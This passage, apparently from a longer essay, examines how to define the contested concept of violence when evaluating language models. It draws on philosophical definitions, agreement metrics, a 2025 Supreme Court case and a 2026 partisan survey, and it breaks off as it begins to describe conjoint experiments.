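# The Concept of Violence in Language Models, and How to Define Contested Moral Concepts for Machine Evaluation

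## What it means to match ordinary usage

Courts, schools, newspapers and website moderators all use the everyday concept of violence, but they do not always apply it to the same things. Large language models (programs that learn from huge collections of text to continue a piece of writing) now apply it too, when people ask them to flag violent posts or to judge whether a film plot suits a child. It is hard to tell whether the models match ordinary usage, because people differ on what counts as violence.

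In one invented case, a man waits outside a bar and beats another man until the victim cannot stand. In another, a woman writes on a public page, under a former colleague's photograph, that he is worthless and that the whole office laughed at him. Almost everyone readily calls the beating violence. People disagree about whether the insult is violence, even when they agree on all the facts, including what she wrote, how many people read it, and that she meant it to hurt and it did.

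A beating combines force, bodily injury, intent to harm and an unwilling victim, so it meets almost any standard of violence. An insult meant to hurt has the intent and the unwilling victim, but it lacks the force, and the injury is distress. Whether someone counts it as violence depends on whether they think violence is fundamentally physical force or the violation of a person. Philosophers have developed these two ideas into a narrow and a broad conception of violence. A beating is violence under both, so a model could agree with people about every beating, stabbing and shooting in a test and still apply a different standard from theirs.

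### Definitions and prototypes

On the classical theory of concepts, a concept has a definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes as a set of conditions. Each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient, so the concept applies to exactly the cases that meet all of them. Those cases are the concept's extension. The standard example is "bachelor", whose conditions are "unmarried" and "man". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), much of the theory's appeal is that the same few components explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things under it and what it refers to.

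Attempts to define concepts have a poor record, though. Edmund Gettier challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, and philosophers have since written dozens of papers without agreeing on a replacement. Psychologists raised a different problem when they found that some members of a category seem to be better members than others. People judge apples more typical of fruit than plums, and they are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. A definition of fruit is consistent with these findings but doesn't explain them.

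Ludwig Wittgenstein had already suggested that a word need not have a definition. He gave the example of games, which share no single feature that makes them games but overlap in the way family members do when some have the same nose and others the same walk. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that this idea of family resemblance gave rise to prototype theories in psychology. A prototype is a summary of the most typical cases, and a new case falls under the concept if it has enough of the properties in the summary.

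Resemblance to a prototype cannot fully explain how people apply concepts either. Most people, including children, hold that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the prototype theory works best for quick, unreflective judgments. Some theorists allow one concept to have several kinds of structure, with a prototype for fast sorting and something more like a theory for considered answers. When researchers collect labels, a respondent who clicks through fifty items in five minutes may therefore draw on a different part of the concept than one who writes a paragraph about each item.

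The two accounts differ on borderline cases. If violence has a definition, every case either meets it or doesn't. A case looks borderline only because a fact is missing, because a word in the definition is vague (for example, it may be unclear how much force is required), or because two people have different definitions. A single condition can settle whether something counts as violence. If the definition requires physical force, an insult doesn't count however cruel it is, while a light slap may well count.

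A prototype works more like a count of features. Suppose that the typical case of violence has five features (bodily contact, force, injury, intent to harm, an unwilling victim) and that any three are enough to call an act violence. The beating has all five. The insult has two for certain and a third if distress counts as injury, so it is at the threshold, where small differences in how people weigh the features change the answer. If the insult is crueller, or two hundred strangers join in, more people should call it violence. Agreement that the act is violence should also fall gradually from the beating to a shove to the insult, with no sharp drop where force disappears.

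An even split on one item could come from two camps with firm definitions or from many people near a threshold. A series of cases that vary one feature at a time is better evidence of which explanation is right, though still imperfect, because a definition containing a phrase like "serious harm" will also produce gradual change in judgments.

### Disputes that argument does not settle

Separate labels, such as "physical violence" and "psychological harm", often don't end the disagreement about the insult. They should end it if people disagree only because they use one word for two things.

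Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that a dispute over how to apply a term can be genuine, with respectable arguments on each side, even if no argument can settle it. Two people who argue over whether a picture is a work of art, unlike two who argue over whether it is in oils or in tempera, don't agree about what the words mean, and neither will give up the term when someone points out that they use it differently.

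Gallie's model was an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles, with no points or judges. Each team has its own style, such as relying on speed or on direction, and "the champions" means the team that plays the game best. Supporters of every team call their own side the champions. Even if they all admit that one team currently has the largest and loudest following, the other teams' supporters do not concede, because they never claimed to be the most numerous. This matters for an evaluation that scores a model against the most common answer, because people in the minority on whether an insult is violence would not accept that a head count had refuted them.

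Gallie set out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must express a favourable appraisal of some achievement. The achievement must be complex, and people must be able to rank its parts in different orders of importance. The concept must also be open, meaning that nobody can predict how new circumstances will modify it. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept and must have some understanding of their criteria. The last two conditions distinguish an essentially contested concept from a confused one. All parties must trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

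Violence meets some of these conditions easily. It is complex, people rank its parts differently, and the internet has produced cases that nobody foresaw. But it is hardly an achievement, and no one hopes that debate will perfect an original example of it. The criminologist de Haan (2008) nonetheless titled a chapter *Violence as an Essentially Contested Concept*, and the phrase does fit in a looser sense, because people dispute the proper use of the word, they have reasons, and no neutral procedure settles the matter. In *Violence and Political Theory*, Frazer and Hutchings go further and urge theorists to stop looking for a determinate definition of political violence.

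Disputes over what counts as violence are heated partly because the word describes and evaluates at once. Philosophers call such concepts thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "kind", "courageous" and "cruel" as examples and contrasts them with thin concepts like "right" and "bad", which carry little or no description. A post on The Ethics Blog, using "murder" and "exploitation" as examples, explains that thick words attract political movements because showing that a practice fits the description also shows that people must oppose it.

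Survey answers about violence are hard to interpret because some people use the word to describe harmful force, while others use it only for force they consider wrong. If a police officer tackles a gunman to the ground and breaks the gunman's wrist, one respondent may call this violence because the officer used force and caused an injury. Another may say it isn't violence because the officer did nothing wrong. They agree about what happened, and quite possibly about whether it was right, but give opposite labels. Researchers also can't assume that everyone who calls an act violent is condemning it, because people speak without contradiction of justified violence in self-defence.

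### Analysing a concept and engineering one

An evaluation needs a standard of correctness, which can come from how people already use a concept or from a proposal about how they should use it. *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder, 2023) starts with the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. She might be describing what people's concept of war already covers, which is conceptual analysis. She might be making a claim about war itself, regardless of people's concept of it. Or she might be proposing a concept of war that people ought to adopt, which is conceptual engineering. "Online insults are violence" can be read in the same three ways, and many arguments about it fail to distinguish them.

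*What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (Chalmers, 2020) defines conceptual engineering as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts, and contrasts the question "What is X?" with "What should X be?" *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with chance. Analysis examines the everyday concept, while engineering produced the mathematician's probability measure, a function with exact properties that suits statisticians' needs. The paper takes the engineering approach to "AI assistant", partly because so new a term might not yet pick out a stable concept. "Violence" is an old word with entrenched uses, so stipulating a definition requires a different reason, most obviously that usage is divided and the task requires a definite boundary.

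Gabriel and colleagues also separate moralised definitions, which refer to moral facts, from non-moralised ones. The officer who tackles the gunman is violent under a non-moralised definition such as "intentional use of force against a person", but not under a moralised one such as "wrongful use of force". A designer who wants to use the label without implying blame has to make that choice openly.

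Some philosophers doubt that conceptual engineering can succeed. Herman Cappelen, whose work Koch and colleagues review, holds that the factors that fix what words mean are too messy to grasp and beyond anyone's control. Mark Pinder replies that local projects do not need such control. A football pundit can announce that she will use "statistician" for fans who never play but know all the numbers, and the definition succeeds if her audience follows her. A definition in the instructions for a test is local in the same way. It succeeds if annotators and models apply it as written, whether or not other English speakers adopt it.

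It is unclear how far a stipulated definition, one laid down for a purpose, can depart from ordinary usage before it changes the subject. The word "fish" may once have covered whales, and people who now exclude them still seem to be talking about fish. But a definition of violence that excluded stabbings would change the subject. When a definition departs too far, a designer can do what Chalmers describes as different-word engineering and give the new concept its own name, such as "physical attack". However, the new name lacks the force of the old one, which is often why people wanted the old one.

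A model that calls the insult violence may depart from ordinary usage, from an instruction, or from neither. Only a departure from ordinary usage is relevant to whether the model uses the word as people do.

### Four things a model could match

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the preceding text. An evaluator gets a label by taking the most probable of the permitted answers, or by sampling many answers and counting how often each occurs.

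An evaluator has to choose which aspect of ordinary usage a model should match. One option is the majority label, the answer that more respondents gave than any other. Another is the label distribution, the share of respondents who gave each answer. A third is the ordering of cases by typicality, from the clearest examples of violence to the most doubtful. Respondents have to rate typicality separately, because the label distribution does not measure it. For example, people agree that a plum is a fruit but find it less typical than an apple. The evaluator could also compare the model's reasons with the reasons people give for their answers.

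Suppose 100 people each answer whether the public insult is violence, and two models answer the same question 100 times each. All the figures are invented.

| | Violence | Not violence | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 40 | 8 |
| Model A | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 44 | 48 | 8 |

Model A matches the majority label and Model B does not, but Model B's answers come close to the actual split among people, while Model A's show almost no disagreement. Suppose people also rate a slap as more typical of violence than the insult, and Model B does too but Model A does not. Suppose, too, that most people who answered "violence" mention the public humiliation, whereas Model A's explanation is that the woman threatened her colleague with physical harm, which she did not do. Model A then passes only one of the four tests, the majority label, which is the one evaluators find easiest to run.

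The right test depends on how the model will be used. A moderation tool has to return a single decision for each post, so the majority label may be a reasonable target, at least for items with a large majority. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for a survey needs it to reproduce the distribution of answers. It is less clear that a model acting as one judge should reproduce a population's split, because the split mostly reflects disagreement between people rather than uncertainty within each person. Such a judge might do better to give one answer and state the rival criteria fairly, which is roughly what Gallie expected of anyone who uses a concept knowing that it is contested.

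### Kappa and total variation distance

The simplest score for majority labels is the percentage of items on which model and people agree, and it can flatter a useless model. If people call 80 of 100 items violence, a program that answers "violence" every time agrees with them on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the program that always gives the same label, pₒ is 0.80 and pₑ is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80, so kappa is 0. A model that calls 80 items violence, as people do, and agrees with them on 70 violent items and 10 non-violent ones also has an observed agreement of 0.80. Its chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less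 agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa depends on the mix of items, so values from test sets with different mixes are not directly comparable. With 50 violent and 50 non-violent items, and a model that uses each label equally often, the same 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. Kappa computed on majority labels also counts an error on the insult, where 52 people in 100 chose the majority label, the same as an error on the beating.

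Total variation distance keeps that information. For one item, with P the distribution of people's answers and Q the model's, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

For Model A on the insult, this gives ½ × (0.45 + 0.37 + 0.08) = 0.45, and for Model B, ½ × (0.08 + 0.08 + 0) = 0.08. Halving the sum avoids counting each change twice, since any share one answer gains is lost by the others. The result is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

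A distance of 0 is not a realistic target when the human figures come from a sample. Two groups of 100 people drawn from a population that splits 52, 40 and 8 would differ by about 0.07 on average through chance alone. Model B, at 0.08, is therefore about as close to the respondents as a second group of respondents would be.

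## Philosophical definitions of violence and their counterexamples

People who disagree about whether an insult is violence may be using different definitions, even if none of them could state theirs. Philosophers, health officials and legislators have tried to define violence, and their critics have mostly responded with counterexamples. A counterexample is either something nearly everyone calls violence that the definition excludes, or something hardly anyone calls violence that it includes.

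The English word "violence" is related to two Latin words, *violentia*, meaning vehement force, and *violare*, meaning to infringe. *Two Concepts of Violence* (Bufacchi, 2005) divides modern definitions along the same lines. The narrow conception, which Bufacchi calls minimalist, defines violence as intentional, excessive or destructive force, and the broad conception, which he calls comprehensive, defines it as a violation of rights.

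### Violence as force

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady defends the narrow conception, starting from ordinary usage. People normally use "violence" for one person forcibly injuring another, and dictionaries add damage to property. Force alone is not enough to make an act violent, since it takes force to drag a drowning swimmer ashore. John Dewey illustrated the distinction in 1916 with dynamite, which he called energy when it blows up rocks and violence when it blows up people.

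Coady also warned, on practical grounds, in *The Idea of Violence* (1986) that a definition broad enough to cover every social injustice encourages people to believe they face one problem with one solution. A mugging and an unfair pension law may both be wrong, but a police patrol can prevent only the mugging. The narrow conception counts only the mugging as violence, and people who disagree about pensions can still apply it in the same way.

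Finlay (2017), in *The Concept of Violence in International Theory*, describes a "Strict Conception" on which violence is the intentional infliction of severe harm, typically by sudden, forceful and sensational means. This definition has difficulty with severe harm caused by quiet actions. John Harris had criticized this view in 1980 with a case from Belfast during the Troubles, where children strung cheese wire between two lampposts to injure soldiers riding past on vehicles. The children could take their time tying the wire, and nothing they did was violent in the way that a punch is, but Harris still called it an act of violence. He also gave the examples of a poisoner and a killer who slides a stiletto slowly between a victim's ribs. Conversely, someone can stir a cup of tea violently without committing an act of violence.

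Coady concedes that slow poisoning, at least, is not violence on a strict definition. He can fairly reply that it is still murder, and that a definition of violence need not cover every wicked way to kill. But the strict definition also implies that a woman whose husband has been poisoning her for months has suffered no violence from him, which is a strange conclusion.

Harris also argued that if poisoning is violence because it does the same harm as stabbing, then failing to prevent that harm should be violence too, so people who let others die of deprivation commit violence. This step is weaker than the step from stabbing to poisoning. Poisoning resembles stabbing in more than its result, since the poisoner also intends the death and chooses a method to cause it, while someone who ignores a famine appeal does neither.

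Robert Audi's 1971 analysis broadens the narrow conception without abandoning it. He lists three sorts of violence: a physical attack on, or vigorous physical abuse of or struggle against, a person or animal; highly vigorous psychological abuse, or a "sharp, caustic psychological attack"; and the vigorous destruction of property, with further clauses for arson and malice. The appeal of this definition is that it covers a husband who terrorises his wife for years without hitting her, which fits the view of many domestic abuse researchers that living in fear is part of the violence itself.

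The problem with Audi's definition is the word "vigorous", which he admitted was vague. The woman who insulted her former colleague was certainly caustic, but people could disagree about whether one post is an attack, and whether it is sharp enough, much as they disagree about "violence". Poisoning raises the same difficulty, since it isn't vigorous and counts only if "attack" is read broadly enough to include putting poison in someone's tea.

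### Violence as violation

Newton Garver thought that violence had more to do with violation than with force. People have rights over their bodies and a right to dignity, and someone can violate either without physical contact. The best argument for this view is that force matters to its victims because of what it does to them. If humiliation or confinement does the same thing, it seems arbitrary to call only force violence.

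Audi objected to defining violence as the violation of a person's rights because boxing and wrestling are plainly violent, even though the contestants have agreed to fight and nobody's rights are violated. Joseph Betz objected that the definition is also too broad, since it would make every social wrong an act of violence, including a landlord's keeping a deposit he owes.

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), the peace researcher Johan Galtung reasoned that a society is not at peace while its members suffer needless privation, and that since peace is the absence of violence, the privation must be violence. He held that violence is present wherever outside influences keep people's "actual somatic and mental realizations" below their potential. This definition depends largely on whether the harm is avoidable. On his account, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was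 hardly violence, because nobody could have prevented it, but the same death is violence in a world with the medicine to cure the disease. Such violence can occur without any individual committing it. Galtung called it structural violence because it is built into a society's institutions and shows up as unequal power and unequal life chances.

The strongest argument for Galtung's definition is the number of deaths it covers. Poverty and preventable disease kill far more people than street crime does, so reserving a word as alarming as "violence" for street crime may direct attention to the smaller problem. But the definition also covers far more than avoidable deaths. If a gifted child falls below her potential because her school has no piano, and someone could have bought one, the definition counts this as violence. John Keane complained that such a broad definition makes violence impossible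 to distinguish from misery or alienation.

Galtung's definition can also be used to justify violence, which is particularly awkward for a peace researcher. People commonly accept violence in self-defence, so if an unjust economy is violent, force against those who run it begins to look like self-defence. Galtung resisted that inference, but Finlay notes that the Red Army Faction, a West German militant group, used the idea of structural violence to justify targeting bankers.

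Bufacchi later defined violence as a violation of integrity, in the everyday sense of wholeness or intactness (Tronto 2010, reviewing his book *Violence and social justice*). Violence takes something from its victim and breaks a physical or psychological unity. It can be an act or an omission, and the agent can either intend the violation or merely be able to foresee it, which gives four forms. Bufacchi thinks violence is bad because having one's integrity violated brings humiliation and powerlessness.

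This makes his account broad about methods and fairly narrow about institutions. The insult under the photograph could well count as violence if it really breaks something in the man it targets, but structural violence does not count. Bufacchi would rather call exploitation "exploitation", because stretching "violence" to cover it weakens the word. He also worries that if injustice is called violence, people who believe violence is biologically inevitable will come to think injustice is too. His definition does not require violence to be wrong. *Why is Violence Bad?* (Bufacchi, 2007) treats fighting off a rapist as violence that is not wrong.

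Because perpetrators and victims both have a stake in whether an act is called violent, Bufacchi leaves the judgment to an impartial third party. Tronto doubts that this settles much. She imagines a woman who finds it natural that her husband slaps her when she comments on how many beers he has drunk. Even if she feels no humiliation, an impartial observer may insist that he has violated her integrity. But an observer who believed that colonialism had a civilising mission might look at psychologically devastated Algerians and see only isolated misfortunes, so someone still has to decide which observers count as impartial.

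Bufacchi (2022) has himself since questioned the account, asking in *Three questions about violence* whether violence can be done to something already broken. If violence means breaking what was intact, a guard who beats a prisoner after years of torture has less left to break, but nobody would call the beatings in the tenth year less violent than those in the first. He also distinguishes unwanted from unconsented violence, which matters when, for example, a patient consents to an amputation without wanting it.

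### The words "or power"

The World Health Organization's *World report on violence and health* (2002) defines violence for public health as the intentional use of "physical force or power", threatened or actual, against oneself, another person, or a group or community. The use must result in, or be highly likely to result in, injury, death, psychological harm, maldevelopment or deprivation.

The WHO included "or power" in its definition so that it would cover threats, intimidation and neglect. A definition limited to force would leave out a toddler starved by the adults at home. A doctor who treats that child and a beaten one wants both in the same statistics, because both need protection from the adults they live with.

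The definition doesn't require the use of power to be wrongful, excessive or unwanted, so read literally it counts some ordinary exercises of power as violence. A manager who dismisses a worker uses power on purpose, and psychological harm and deprivation may well follow. The same is true of a judge who sends a burglar to prison. A defender can reply that a health agency is deciding what to prevent rather than whom to blame, and that it can narrow the definition when it measures something specific. That is a good defence of the definition as a tool for health agencies, but it gives up the claim that the definition matches the limits of the word's ordinary use.

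The WHO's definition is also unusual in requiring that the agent intend to use force or power, but not that they intend the harm. By this definition, a father who causes brain damage by shaking a crying baby to quiet it has committed violence, but a driver who skids on ice and injures someone has not.

### Finlay's double intention

Quiet killings are counterexamples to the narrow conception of violence because it emphasizes suddenness and force. Finlay's conception is roughly as narrow but focuses on the agent's intentions instead. On his account, a violent agent intends both to inflict destructive harm and to do it by a technique that removes or gets around the target's means of escape or defence.

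A punch combines the two, because its speed both makes the fist hit harder and shortens the time the victim has to duck, which Finlay calls the response window. A gun shortens the window further by working at a distance. Cheese wire is nearly invisible until a soldier has reached it. A secret poison makes death certain before the victim suspects anything, so Finlay describes the response window as "measured in negative units". On Finlay's account, the cases Harris used against the narrow conception are some of its clearest examples.

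Finlay requires the harm to be destructive in order to exclude theft, since burglars also strike when their victims cannot resist. He compares what the victim loses with what the assailant gains. When a hacker empties a bank account and spends the money, the gain equals the loss, and the harm is appropriative. A killer does not gain the life that the victim loses, so the harm is destructive. Drugging a stranger and stealing a kidney is closer to killing than to hacking, because a few thousand pounds on the black market is a different kind of thing from the victim's health and bodily integrity. Finlay grants that the line can blur. If a rich robber takes a poor man's last £1,000, the sums match, but the robber gains some luxuries and the victim may go hungry.

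Finlay can also explain why violence is especially hard to justify. Someone who sets out to defeat a victim's defences makes the harm more likely, is usually more to blame than someone who is merely careless, and may leave the victim no way to resist except violence.

One objection is that anyone serious about harming another person would try to defeat that person's defences, so all determined harm would count as violence. Finlay replies with the example of a gangster who wants his relative's killer dead. He can gather evidence and help to secure a death sentence, or he can plant a bomb in the man's car. Even if both are equally likely to succeed, only the trial gives the man a chance to defend himself. If the gangster's investigator fabricates the evidence, the prosecution also becomes an act of violence.

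The account has some uncomfortable implications. Someone might falsely tell a head teacher that the school janitor is rumoured to have downloaded child pornography, knowing that the janitor will lose his job. Finlay finds it hard to see how this differs from other violence. When rebels in Tripoli fired into the air to celebrate victory in 2011, falling bullets caused casualties. Finlay classes this as "callous recklessness" rather than violence because the rebels intended no harm.

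By the same reasoning, some insults may be violence and others may not. Finlay allows that abuse may be violence when the speaker keeps it up so loudly that the target cannot answer, and that hate speech may be violence when someone posts it anonymously on billboards. The man insulted under his own photograph can write back, although this becomes harder if two hundred strangers join in.

### Seven conditions and five cases

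The definitions disagree about a fairly short list of conditions, each of which works as a yes-or-no question.

- Must there be physical force? The narrow conception requires it. Audi requires it for only some kinds of violence, and the other definitions do without it.
- Must the agent intend the harm? Finlay and the narrow conception say yes. For Bufacchi it is enough that the agent could foresee it, for the WHO that the agent meant to use force or power, and Galtung needs no intention at all.
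- Can damage to property count? It can for Audi, for Finlay (if it harms people) and on the dictionary version of the narrow conception. The WHO requires a person or group as the target.
- Can an omission count? Bufacchi, Galtung and the WHO all say yes. Finlay excludes negligence and ordinary failures to help, but he treats a siege that starves a city as violence.
- Does consent rule violence out? Audi's boxers suggest not. Without a consent condition, however, a definition has to exclude surgery in some other way. With one, it may excuse footbinding when the victim has learned to accept it.
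- Is a threat enough, or must the agent carry it out? The WHO counts threats explicitly, and the narrow conception leaves them out unless someone adds a clause.
- Must there be an agent at all? Only Galtung drops the requirement, though a state or a company can act intentionally through its officers and so satisfy most of the others.

Five cases distinguish the definitions, provided the facts of each case stay the same. A surgeon removes a tumour from a consenting patient. A man kills his wife by putting a slow, tasteless poison in her tea. A father who wants his bedridden daughter dead gives her no food until she dies. A stranger smashes the windows of an empty parked car at night. Someone sends a short, calm, anonymous letter threatening to kill the recipient, who is then too frightened to leave the house. Most of the verdicts below are inferred from the wording of the definitions, because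 the sources do not address all five cases.

| | Narrow conception | Audi | Galtung | WHO | Violation of integrity | Double intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | No | No | No | Yes, if read literally | Unclear | No |
| Poisoning | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starving a dependant | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smashing an empty car | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
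| Death threat | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The narrow conception counts breaking a car window as violence, but not murdering one's wife with poison. Its defenders could drop property from the definition, but they would then lose the dictionary's support, and the definition would still exclude the poisoning.

Under the WHO definition, surgery is violence because an incision is an intentional use of force that injures. No health agency treats surgery as violence, so the WHO's staff must be applying a condition about consent or benefit that the definition does not contain. Bufacchi's definition has a similar gap, since a scalpel breaks the body's intactness. The natural reply, that the surgeon restores more than she breaks, makes the classification depend on how well the operation turns out.

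Under Galtung's definition, damaging the car is violence if its owner needs it to reach her job or her dialysis, because the damage holds her below her potential. It probably isn't if she has three other cars. The case of the starving daughter is useful for examining Finlay's distinction between violence and neglect. Her father intends her death and relies on her being unable to get up and eat, so he has both of the intentions in Finlay's definition, as in a siege. A neighbour who heard her crying and did nothing would have neither. The death threat is harder for Finlay's definition to cover, because a threat warns the victim and so gives them more opportunity to respond before the killing. But if the letter is meant only to terrify, its anonymity may serve to prevent any defence against the terror.

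Answers to cases like these suggest which definition a person or a language model is applying, even if they can't state it. Someone who counts the car case as violence but not the poison case is probably using a definition based on force.

### Starvation in the Supreme Court

In *Delligatti v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether letting someone starve is a use of physical force. Federal law adds at least five years in prison for anyone who uses or carries a gun during a "crime of violence". The statute defines this as a felony that prosecutors can prove only by showing that the offender used physical force against someone else or their property, or tried or threatened to. The defendant, who had recruited gang members to kill a suspected police informant and given them a loaded revolver, argued that attempted murder under New York law was not a crime of violence.

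The argument was less absurd than it sounds, because courts applying this definition must ignore what the defendant did and ask whether the offence always involves force. New York law allows a murder conviction for an omission, as when a parent kills a child by withholding food. If starving a child involves no use of force, then murder does not always involve force, and even a plot to murder someone with a revolver falls outside the definition.

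Seven of the nine justices rejected this. Justice Thomas, writing for them, built on a 2014 decision about domestic violence. That decision reasoned that nobody can cause bodily injury without force in the legal sense, which includes poison, disease and laser beams. It added that anyone who knowingly applies such force uses it, so a poisoner uses force even though sprinkling powder into a drink takes hardly any effort. Thomas extended this reasoning to omissions. He argued that parents who refuse to feed their child cause his death as surely as if they had poisoned him, because he would not have died but for their choice. He also argued that people can use things by doing nothing. A car owner uses the rain to wash a car by leaving it in the street, and a mother who wants her child dead uses bleach by letting the child drink it.

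Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Jackson, dissented with the example of a lifeguard who sees his enemy drowning and does nothing to save him. The lifeguard is a bad man and may be guilty of a serious crime, but Gorsuch denied that it was a crime of violence. He read the statute as requiring the offender to actively employ a violent or extreme physical act, knowingly or intentionally, to harm another person or that person's property. He also imagined the lifeguard tricking a swimmer into a deadly current, which is an act rather than an omission but still involves no force.

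Gorsuch had some evidence about usage. A lower-court judge had found 47 non-specialist examples of the phrase "use of physical force" in a large database of American English, all referring to physical contact. This weakens Thomas's rain example, because people may speak of using the rain without calling it a use of physical force. The examples are weaker evidence about where the phrase stops applying. Writers mostly mention usual cases, such as punches and kicks, so the sample may not include any case of a child being starved, whether or not the phrase would apply to one.

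Thomas's stronger argument relied on the term that the statute was defining. He wrote that intentional murder is the "prototypical" crime of violence, so a reading of the definition that leaves murder out is probably mistaken. Gorsuch answered that when legislators write an express definition, judges must follow it even where it departs from the word's ordinary meaning. Thomas used that ordinary meaning to interpret the definition, while Gorsuch wanted the definition to replace it. A judge, an annotator or a model applying a written definition of violence may take either approach.

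The ruling is poor evidence that starvation is violence in ordinary English. The Court was interpreting one phrase in one statute, and its method required it to classify murder with a revolver and murder by starvation the same way. Excluding murder from "crimes of violence" looked worse than including murder by starvation.

### Starting from paradigm cases

Thomas used a case that everyone accepts to correct a definition, but some philosophers hold that accepted cases are all anyone has. McCreery (2020) argues in *On the Politicization of Violence Within Reductive and Non-reductive Accounts of Violence* that each person has a "Paradigm Case Core Conception of Violence", a growing list of the actions, events and relationships that the person has interpreted as violence. Some entries come from experience, but most probably come from the testimony of others. No two people have the same list,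 but people whose lists overlap form communities that oppose other communities. McCreery concludes that no apolitical conception of violence is possible.

In his main argument, he defines the political in terms of sustained relationships among members of a community. Violence always involves a relationship, for example between an attacker and a victim or between an economic system and those it oppresses. An apolitical concept of violence would therefore require violence without a relationship, which is absurd.

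By this argument, teaching and lending money would also be political, since they are relationships too. McCreery goes on to use "political" for matters of party, public institutions and forms of government, but nothing about those follows from the fact that a punch involves two people. A socialist and a conservative can agree that the beating outside the bar is violence.

McCreery is more convincing when he turns to what definitions exclude. Hannah Arendt defined violence as a means to an end, which leaves no place for structural violence. Her definition therefore spares institutions a damaging label that Galtung's applies to them, so choosing between definitions can favour one side of a political dispute. That doesn't mean people who have settled on a definition must then apply it politically. McCreery grants that his argument may appear to beg the question and that he cannot prove his conclusion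 with certainty. Frazer and Hutchings reach a similar conclusion by examining how political theorists have settled the relation between violence and politics, and they find every settlement unstable.

The paradigm-case account only partly explains disagreement. Its claim that two people disagree about the insult because they have different lists of violent acts is close to circular. Its explanation of how lists grow is more informative. If experience and empathy add entries, then people who have suffered online abuse, or have listened closely to someone who has, should call the insult violence more often than other people with the same politics. A survey could test this. But while a definition at least implies a pattern of answers across many cases, McCreery gives no rule for deciding when a new case is similar enough to an old one to join the list. Two people with identical lists could still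 disagree about the insult, and the account would not explain why.

McCreery also discusses political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research project on protest campaigns, which defines nonviolent resistance as unarmed civilian action that neither uses nor threatens physical harm against the opponent. A later version of the project's dataset lets coders record a mixture of violent and nonviolent actions within a campaign. McCreery takes this as a sign that nobody can fully separate the two, but coders must be able to tell violent actions from nonviolent ones to record a mixture. They can do so because they share a stipulated definition, even if some of them would also call other things violence.

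One of McCreery's own examples suggests that some entries on the list have little to do with politics. The psychologist Joshua Greene asked people about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. McCreery reports that 87 per cent would throw a switch that diverts it and kills one person, but only 31 per cent would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene attributes the difference to an automatic alarm in the brain that responds to "prototypically violent" acts such as hitting, slapping and pushing. If he is right, bodily force may be central to nearly everyone's concept of violence, whatever their party, and politics would matter mainly for less central cases, such as insults and unjust institutions. However, Greene did not ask people which of the two acts they would call violence.

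## Surveys of what people call violence

Researchers have asked people directly what counts as violence, although many asked instead about a related term, such as "political violence" or "terrorism", or about how serious an act was.

### Six acts and two parties

In early April 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 American adults whether they would consider each of six acts political violence. Miles Kendrick and Brian Schaffner of Tufts University ran the survey and reported the results in *Democrats and Republicans disagree on what political violence even is* (Good Authority, 2026). They gave these figures for four of the acts, except that the Democratic figure for armed attacks is calculated from the 27-point gap they reported.

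| Act | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Physically assaulting a politician or official | 93% | 93% |
| Armed attacks on protesters | 95% | 68% |
| Using the military against civilians | 89% | 34% |
| Celebrating or praising a public figure's death | about 25% | about 60% |

Most Democrats and most Republicans also counted detaining or imprisoning people for political reasons as violence, though the share was 13 percentage points lower among Republicans. Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to say the same of occupying public or private spaces during a protest, which many activists regard as a model of nonviolence.

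Democrats count more of what governments do and more of what happens to protesters as violence, while Republicans count more of what protesters do and more speech, so neither party has the broader concept overall. The Republican answers are hard to reconcile with a definition based on physical force, which should cover the soldiers more readily than the cheering. If about 60 per cent of Republicans counted the cheering and 34 per cent counted the soldiers, then at least a quarter counted the cheering but not the soldiers.

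The survey doesn't establish that these people have an odd concept of violence. "Using the military against civilians" specifies who acts but not what they do, so one respondent may picture soldiers firing into a crowd while another pictures them standing guard outside a courthouse. The word "political" is also a problem, because someone could think that a shooting by soldiers is violence but classify it as war or law enforcement rather than as political.

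The survey also took place under a Republican president. Kendrick and Schaffner offer two explanations for the gap over government action. Earlier studies have linked right-wing views to deference to authority, and people may also be more forgiving of a government run by their own party. The gap should persist under a Democratic president if deference explains it, but shrink or reverse if party loyalty does. A single survey cannot separate these explanations from each other or from respondents' views about soldiers.

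Timing may also have affected the item on celebrating a death. A gunman had killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk seven months earlier, and conservative media had heavily covered people on the left who reportedly cheered. Some respondents were probably thinking of those people. If the most recent celebrations had come from the right, Democrats and Republicans might have answered differently.

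### Conjoint experiments

A poll question describes a case with several features at once, so nobody can tell whether respondents reacted to the soldiers, the civilians or the president. A conjoint experiment separates the effects of these features. The researcher writes a template for a case with a slot for each feature, a computer fills each slot at random, and respondents label the resulting cases.

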